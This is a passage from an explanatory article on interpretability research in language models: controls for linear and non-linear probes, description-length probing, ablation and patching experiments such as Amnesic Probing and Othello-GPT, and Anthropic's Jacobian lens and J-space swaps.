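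The choice of probe matters more for some properties than for others. It made little difference for film reviews, but Li and Subramani found that non-linear probes recovered words' dictionary forms better, particularly in later layers, where that information is still present but harder for a linear probe to use. When Hewitt and Liang probed for the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate than the simpler one, but it scored higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

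Control accuracy also doesn't always measure the probe's separate contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method in which the language model does the classifying itself, after a learned prompt, and found that it reached 74.48% on random tags. The model's training had evidently made it better at learning arbitrary labels. High selectivity can be misleading too, since the table shows an untrained network with a selectivity of 20.6. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the property, but that inference seems too strong unless an untrained network scores much lower.

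A control task is most useful when it matches the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would lead the model to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

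### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's accuracy and the effort behind it in one number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ and there are $K$ classes, the total length is

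$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ now stands for the activations and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A label that the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.

Suppose the labels of eight film reviews are encoded in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take 0.64 and 0.30 bits, for a total of 2.9. A probe that learns more slowly from a different set of activations, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, needs 6.9 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy with enough data, but the labels follow a simpler pattern in the first set of activations.

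Voita and Titov applied this method to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell below lists the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before context | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

For the word vectors, accuracy is higher on the random tags than on the real ones, which makes no sense if accuracy measures what the vectors encode. Code length is shorter for the real tags, as it should be. Across ten different probe designs on these vectors, the random tags had higher accuracy in eight and a shorter code length in none.

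However, the two methods rank ELMo's layers differently. Selectivity is higher in the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), but the code for the real tags is shorter in the first. The control figures show that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer. This makes the control task harder there and raises selectivity, even though parts of speech are no easier to extract. Selectivity is therefore a poor way to rank layers, though it is still a good check on a probe.

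### Controls for the network, the wording and the topic

A probe may extract a label easily even when the model's training contributed little to the result. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training. In language models, a network with random layers can still pass on a good deal about each word if it keeps the trained word vectors, which is why the last row of the selectivity table looks so strong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds 100 such networks and counts only what the trained model adds to their scores. On a test of spatial information, the random networks already contained most of the structure. The trained model's advantage in the last layers was about 25 standard deviations, which means it was very unlikely to be chance but doesn't show that it was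 large.

A probe may also score well because certain words in the text predict the label. The simplest check is to train a classifier on word counts alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports how many points each probe's best layer scores above the stronger of two baselines, a word-count classifier and always guessing the most common class. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a probe to beat the word-count classifier by 10 points on the paper's hardest dataset. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.83 for word counts and 0.97 for activations, which is consistent with word counts misreading phrases such as "not bad". For a fair comparison, the word-count classifier needs as much training data as the probe. In the same paper, a word-count classifier for toxic text scored 0.836 with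 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000.

A baseline that uses only word counts is easy to beat, because any competent reader gets more from a text than its vocabulary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a stronger baseline for a probe that predicts which prompts will derail the responses of a model with 70 billion parameters. The probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.866. An identical probe reached 0.72 when the researchers trained it on the activations of a model with 1 billion parameters, which had produced none of the responses. Derailing prompts tend to be ambiguous, and a small model's activations also reflect ambiguity. Only the remaining 14 or so percentage points could reflect something particular to the larger model, and some of those may come from its more detailed processing of the prompt.

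For facts about the world, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) replaces the activations with fixed word vectors, which reflect only which words occur together. Names of cities in the same country tend to occur in similar texts, so these vectors can sort cities by country without anything like a map. The paper therefore separates sorting cities by country from ordering places within a country. A language model would have to do better than the word vectors at the second task to support the claim that it represents geography.

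A probe can score well on new examples by detecting a superficial cue they share with the training set. To probe whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, for example, researchers usually train on benchmark questions and user chats, which also differ in format because benchmarks often use multiple-choice templates. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two factors by adding test material in a casual style and ordinary requests in benchmark format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, length and style, then tests it on four unrelated datasets. Some of the paired prompts mention a benchmark outright, so matching alone could not rule out a probe for the word "benchmark". The separate datasets are therefore the more important safeguard. Probes for truth can similarly detect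 the topics or sentence patterns of the statements rather than their truth.

A probe's score also depends on how the data is split between training and testing. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) keeps all trials that use the same passage on the same side of the split, so that the probe can't score well by recognising a passage. When a probe transfers to new material, its lead over a word-count classifier often grows. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the activation probe on the evaluation datasets.

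### What a good score licenses

A probe can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. Even if it passes them all, that doesn't show that the model uses the property or that the model believes anything. Showing that the model uses the property requires an intervention.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on unseen examples | A reader of this type can predict the label from these activations | Whether the credit belongs to the model, the probe or the wording |
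| A clear margin over word counts and the most common class | The activations make something accessible that word counts do not | Whether another model's activations for the same text would do as well |
| A clear margin over untrained networks | Training made the label easier to recover | Whether the model learned this property or a related one |
| High selectivity or a short code | The labels follow a regularity that the probe can learn without memorising each word | Which regularity it is |
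| Similar accuracy on new topics and templates | The regularity does not depend on the original topics and templates | Whether all the datasets share some other cue |
| A peak at one layer | This reader recovers the label most easily there | Whether the model computes the property at that layer |

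## Changing a representation to see whether the model uses it

To find out whether later layers use a property that a probe can decode, a researcher edits the property in the activation and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

### Three ways to edit an activation

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example of patching. A researcher copies an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation contains something the model needs to locate a landmark.

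Replacing the whole activation carries over everything that differs between the two sentences. Narrower edits change only the activation's projection onto a unit vector $\phi$. In the table, $h$ is the original activation and $h_A$ is the activation from the other run.

| Procedure | Edited activation | Typical measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | $h + (\phi^\top h_A - \phi^\top h)\,\phi$ | How far the output moves towards the other prompt's answer | A random direction, or a source prompt with the same answer |
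| Ablation | $h - (\phi^\top h)\,\phi$ | Loss of accuracy | Removing the same number of random directions |
| Steering | $h + \alpha\phi$ | Change in the probability of chosen outputs | Adding a random vector of the same length |

Researchers usually repeat the edit at many layers and positions. The property may not be represented yet at an early layer, and by a later layer attention may already have copied it to another position, which the edit does not change.

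The controls matter because almost any large change to an activation makes the output worse. Ideally, they should match the size of the edit as well as its type, because removing the same number of directions may not do the same amount of damage. For example, ablating the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the activation $(3, 1)$ removes a vector of length 2.6, while ablating $(0.8, -0.6)$ removes one of length 1.8.

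An edit that has no effect is also ambiguous. The model may encode the same property elsewhere, or, as Makelov and colleagues note, normally inactive components may take over when an ablation disables the usual ones.

### Removing grammatical information from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used ablation to test whether BERT relies on the grammatical properties that probes find in it. They removed one property at a time from the activations that feed BERT's output step, then measured how often the model still identified the right word.

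Ablating the directions used by a single probe is not enough to remove a property, because a new probe can often find it along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier, removed the directions it used, and repeated the process on what remained until a new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of words.

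| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
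| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decode phrase boundaries well from BERT's activations, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction at all. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for syntactic dependencies is almost no evidence that BERT uses them, because removing that information took out 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage.

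Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (rank correlation about 0.09 in absolute value, p = 0.87). They measured the effect as the whole loss, including the part that random removal would also cause. Subtracting the random control's loss in the published figures gives a rank correlation of about 0.6. Six properties are too few to trust either number, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a decodable property can go unused.

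Even that result holds only for one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The task was also easy because BERT could see the word it had to identify. When the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may make slight use of phrase ends when it has to predict a hidden word.

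Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, the researchers gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependencies, so removing the dependency information had also removed other useful information.

### Editing a board that the model never saw

An edit that produces a specific new output is stronger evidence than one that only makes the model worse. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

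The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million random legal games, without any information about the board or the rules. In new games its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

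Li and colleagues then trained probes to decode whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error of 1.7% after the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, they changed the state of one square in the activation. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation $x$ in small steps until the probe returned the desired board $B'$:

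$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(x), B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They edited the activation at the latest move's position in every layer from the fourth onwards. Editing only one layer would not have been enough, because later layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves and partly restore the original board.

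The researchers compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the model's top $N$ choices, counting illegal moves and missed legal ones as errors. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors per case because it was still predicting moves for the old board. The edit reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Random damage would be unlikely to produce the correct moves for a particular new board, and the model could not have memorised continuations from impossible positions.

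Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. To tell whether the disc is black or white, a probe must combine this with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do, as with "not" and "good" in the earlier example. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for "black", "white" and "empty".

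Nanda and colleagues edited the model's representation of the board just by adding one of these directions to the residual stream at each layer. They counted errors in the same way.

| Change to the board | No edit | Edit with the non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The decoded board is a cause of the model's moves, but perhaps not the only one. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full by then, so the model may need only a few local features to find a legal move. Steering the board still worked in these endgames, with 0.11 errors per case, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms work together.

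In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the decoding result to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled positions. The evidence that a model uses the board still comes from experiments that edit its internal representation.

### When an intermediate answer comes too late

Two-hop questions are harder to test than Othello because a model can sometimes answer them without the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested each hop separately in Llama-2, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they checked, for example, whether changing "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" raised the logit lens score for "Stevie" at the end of the phrase. At the best layer, such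 changes raised the score in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

For the second hop, they nudged the activation in whatever direction would most increase the score for Stevie Wonder:

$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\nabla_{h_\ell}\log p_{\text{lens}}(\text{Stevie})$$

If the model used the bridge entity, its output should then move closer to its output for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 61% to 65% of cases, and the larger models did no better. An untrained network gave 50%. The smallest model passed both tests in up to 46% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The rates varied widely by question type, and the largest model passed both tests more than 64% of the time for 12 of the 52 types. These figures measure how often a tiny change moves the output in the right direction,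 so they don't show how much of the answer depends on the bridge entity.

*Hopping Too Late* focuses on questions that a model gets wrong even though it can supply both of the facts needed. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues first removed questions that a model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then selected cases in which the model correctly completed both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but not "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

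They suspected that the order of the layers caused the failures. A transformer has separate parameters in each layer, so the layers that can retrieve John Lennon's wife may come before the layer at which the model has identified John Lennon. To test this, they used back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and reruns the layers above it. With the *Imagine* prompt, the activation from layer 20 might replace the one at layer 8. The earlier layers can then process the later result, without any facts being added to the prompt or the parameters.

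Across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, back-patching at the song title corrected 32% to 66% of the failures. At the last token of the prompt, it corrected 36% to 62%. In the Llama models, back-patching worked better at the last token, which suggests that their failures more often occurred in the second hop.

These rates are generous, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Patching in activations from unrelated prompts equally often would help to measure how many. The evidence for lateness is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 11.9 on average in failed questions and at layer 8.9 in successful ones. Three other models also showed a delay in failed questions, but in the remaining two the entity became readable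 slightly earlier in failed questions than in successful ones. Lateness therefore explains at most some of the failures. Even so, a successful back-patch is the clearest example of knowledge that becomes available too late for the model to express it, because all the information was present and an earlier layer could still use it.

The order of the hops is less regular in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues studied four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On average, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 at the last token, before the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.6 at the subject. They found no reversal for two-hop questions. They also replaced individual activations with those from a run in which they had corrupted the subject with noise. The results suggest that early, partial recall of the answer influences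 the model's choice, while deeper attention layers extract the rest.

### Edits that create the effect they measure

Whether an edit succeeds depends on how well the chosen direction captures the concept. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds it impressive that swapping the Jacobian-lens vectors of an intermediate entity changes the answer to a multi-hop question, but warns that errors in a direction matter more for editing than for reading. If the direction is inaccurate, ablating it leaves part of the concept behind, and steering with it also adds whatever else the direction contains.

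A more serious problem is that an edit can work along a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that simply returns its input $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The output comes entirely from the third unit. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it were changed.

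Suppose the current input is 1, so $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and a researcher patches from an input of 3 along $\phi = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(1, 1, 0)$ and gives $(2, 1, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as if the patch had replaced the value in the third unit, which the network uses. But the patch left that unit unchanged. It changed the second unit instead, based on how the inputs differ in the first.

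Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model favours "Mary" over "John". The researchers used optimisation to find directions that reverse this preference when patched between sentences with the names in a different order. The table shows how far each patch reduced the difference between the two names' scores, where 100% means the average preference disappeared. For the last row, they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation.

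| Patch | Hidden units of one multi-layer perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Changing one direction in the perceptron appears to have a large effect, although replacing all the hidden units slightly strengthens the original preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminates most of the effect, which suggests that the edit created the effect by activating a dormant pathway. Perceptrons are prone to this because their output step discards many dimensions, here at least 2,304 of 3,072. The residual-stream direction holds up much better, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patches there are generally safer.

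According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy network depend on the choice of axes, since after a rotation the supposedly illusory direction takes the role of the one that carries the signal. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components. The two groups disagree partly about what the edit has to prove. A researcher can control a model with a direction that changes its output, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. But the direction is evidence of latent knowledge only if the model normally uses it. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that replacing the whole activation leaves the dormant part unchanged, so the network doesn't produce this effect by itself.

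Comparing a narrow patch with a patch of the whole activation is therefore a useful check, but it isn't conclusive on its own. In the toy network the two patches have exactly the same effect, and in GPT-2 even the better-supported residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole activation. The Othello edits are less prone to this problem because they act on the residual stream. Back-patching replaces entire activations, so it does not depend on a learned direction, but puts them in layers where they would not normally occur.

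### When the map can fit any algorithm

The directions so far are linear, but a model might encode a concept in a more complicated way, which causal abstraction can allow for. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as "which name occurs twice", and trains an alignment map that translates activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, translates the result back into an activation and continues the run. The score is how often the model's output matches what the algorithm would return after the same change to its variable.

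Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly, a flexible enough map can distinguish each input and send the edited activation wherever it will produce the required output. The map then supplies the computation itself, much as a powerful probe can memorise labels.

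Their experiments found the same problem in practice and showed that an intervention can succeed even in a network that has learned nothing. On the task with Mary and John, they aligned randomly initialised language models with the proposed algorithm at 100% accuracy. They also found alignments for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but it assumes that the model encodes the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, but they found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. This suggests measuring the map's complexity along with its accuracy, as Voita and Titov do for probes, and comparing the results with those from an untrained network. The Othello result does well by this standard, because the non-linear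 probe did far worse on an untrained network, and Nanda and colleagues later achieved the same control over the model's moves by adding a single linear direction.

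## The Jacobian lens and what a model can put into words

The logit and tuned lenses estimate which token a model will output next, but a model may also hold a concept that it will mention much later or not at all. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a lens for such concepts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens finds directions that make a given token more likely, now or later, across many contexts. They call content along these directions verbalizable because the model is disposed to put it into words in a suitable context. Their experiments also give some of the clearest evidence that models use information that is not verbalizable.

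### From a small change to a word

A small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at every later one. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes it. Each entry is the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the middle-layer activation. The slopes differ from text to text, because a model puts the same concept to different uses, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

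$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. This gives one square matrix per layer, and the lens uses it in place of all the later layers:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

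If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is the lens vector of one token, the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises that token's score the most on average.

The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but training fits it to the model's output, much like a regression. Suppose an activation contains either 0 or 2 units of "Lennon", and a later layer adds 3 units of "Yoko" whenever "Lennon" exceeds 1. A regression line through the two cases has a slope of 1.5, so it turns 2 units of "Lennon" into 3 units of "Yoko", although the activation doesn't contain any "Yoko" yet. The Jacobian measures only the effect of a very small change. Raising "Lennon" from 0 to 0.01, or from 2 to 2.01, doesn't change "Yoko", so both slopes are zero and the lens returns only "Lennon". Neel Nanda gives this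 explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. Real layers respond less abruptly than the one in this example, so some later computation can still affect the slopes.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered this concept most often on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-hop questions and larger for arithmetic and planned rhymes. The tuned lens came last. On a question with the intermediate concept "Mars" and the answer "red", it returned "red" from 38% of the way through the network. This distortion towards the final answer is expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but its developers consider this an advantage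 because they want to see the intermediate steps.

Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from accounting for words that may appear later in the text as well as the next word. After the name "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

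### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can produce any activation. To pick out a distinctive part of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues combine only a few lens vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of all points these combinations can produce. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

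Suppose the lens vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and only one can be used at a time. The nearest point to the activation $(3,1)$ is then $(3,0)$, which leaves a remainder of $(0,1)$. Here, $(3,0)$ is the J-space component, and it has 90% of the activation's squared length. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions would explain.

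About 25 lens vectors were typically active at once in the middle layers, but the model was not necessarily holding 25 separate ideas, since a token in the readout may only be associated with something the model represents. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". With lists of 80 related words, nearly the whole list appeared in the readouts after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any point.

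### Swapping one concept for another

The main test of whether the model uses these directions is a swap. The researchers measure how much of two lens vectors an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave everything at right angles to both vectors alone. If $V$ is the matrix with the two lens vectors as columns, $V^\dagger$ its pseudoinverse (which recovers the amounts) and $\sigma$ the exchange, the edit is

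$$c=V^\dagger h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Replacing it there with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model they tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

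Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the intermediate swap worked only because the lens vector for "spider" already contained a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The same swap can redirect several different computations. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such relations, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, but the rate depended heavily on the category, with 42 of 48 succeeding for countries and none of 48 for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens vector of the original concept was only weakly active. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them doesn't align with the lens vectors for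 number tokens.

Planned words have similar effects. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens found "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 had started the second line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" made the model write "morning light", changing both the rhyme and the word before it.

Some results don't depend on a swap. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the readout at the last position, 21 first ranked top at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers then patched in directions calculated without the lens, from average differences between ordinary activations. These patches took effect in the same bands of layers, which Nanda considers strong corroboration.

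### Which part of a concept does the work

A successful swap shows that a lens vector can change the answer, but another direction for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, scaled both to the same length, and swapped along each. The J-space component carried only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They did much the same for two-hop questions, using averages over prompts that implied the intermediate concept, and there the J-space component carried 10% to 15%.

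| What the swap had to change | Lens vectors | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item that the model reports having thought of | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| The answer to a two-hop question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the first row, success means the new item was among the model's top five outputs. In the second, it means the matching answer ranked first. For the last column, the researchers reset the concept's J-space content to its original values at every layer, so that later layers could not rebuild the swapped concept there. This removed most of the remainder's effect.

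The gap between 59% and 5% is partly a result of how lens vectors are defined. They are the directions with the largest average effect on the model's output, so the remainder is bound to have less effect in a test of that output. The two-hop result is more informative because the definition doesn't select the vector for "France" by its effect on "Paris".

The swaps are also open to Makelov and colleagues' objection about dormant pathways. Their toy network outputs $2h_2+h_3$, so its slopes are $(0,2,1)$. Applying them to the activation $(1,0,1)$ gives the correct output, 1, because the dormant second unit contributes nothing. But adding $(0,2,1)$ to the activation raises the output by 5, of which 4 comes through the dormant unit. A lens built from slopes can therefore give correct readings even when edits made with it act through a pathway the model never uses. Edits to the residual stream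 are less prone to this problem, and the arithmetic result doesn't use the lens vectors, but the success rates above may still overstate how much the model normally relies on these exact directions.

### Information used without a word for it

The most important experiment for latent knowledge uses passages with lines of limited width. To continue such a passage, a model needs some record of how many characters are already in the line so that it can break the line at the right column. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks. They then repeated each task with every number in the forties swapped for the corresponding number in the sixties.

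| Task | Number tokens in the readout | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break at about the right column | Line break at the same place |
| State the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Over eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the pattern in the readouts held. The count was almost absent from the J-space while the model was only wrapping lines, but it appeared there once a question required it. It appeared most often in the first-letter task, although the model never output a number. Having to use the count in a further step is therefore enough to bring it into the J-space, even when the model is not about to say it.

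The unchanged line break after the swap is weak evidence, because exchanging the amounts of tokens that are barely present hardly alters the activation. But the model breaks lines correctly even though the number tokens are missing, which shows that it can use information about length in a form the lens cannot read. This doesn't show that a single stored count serves all three tasks, because the model may work out the length in another way when asked for it. The researchers have not identified what moves information into the J-space.

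A related experiment measured the hidden information directly instead of inferring it from behaviour, using probes for properties such as verb tense with the J-space component removed from each. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose by several standard deviations in the lens readout, but the probe for real Python code barely moved. The model's representation of what the code is can therefore differ from its verbalizable representation of what it has been asked to imagine.

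The tense of a passage also enters the J-space when the task calls for it. Asked which word came next, the model continued correctly in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word did appear while the model read the same passage to answer when the events took place. In terms of the four claims set out at the start, tense is decodable and used in both cases, but only the second question puts it in a form the model can report from. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can guess where an object is without being aware of seeing it.

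A concept can also be in the J-space without contributing to the task. For eight passages in languages such as Spanish, the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model name the language as French, and changed its example of an author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. This is evidence that these two tasks didn't depend on the concept, because the concept was present before the swap replaced it.

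### What remains when the J-space is removed

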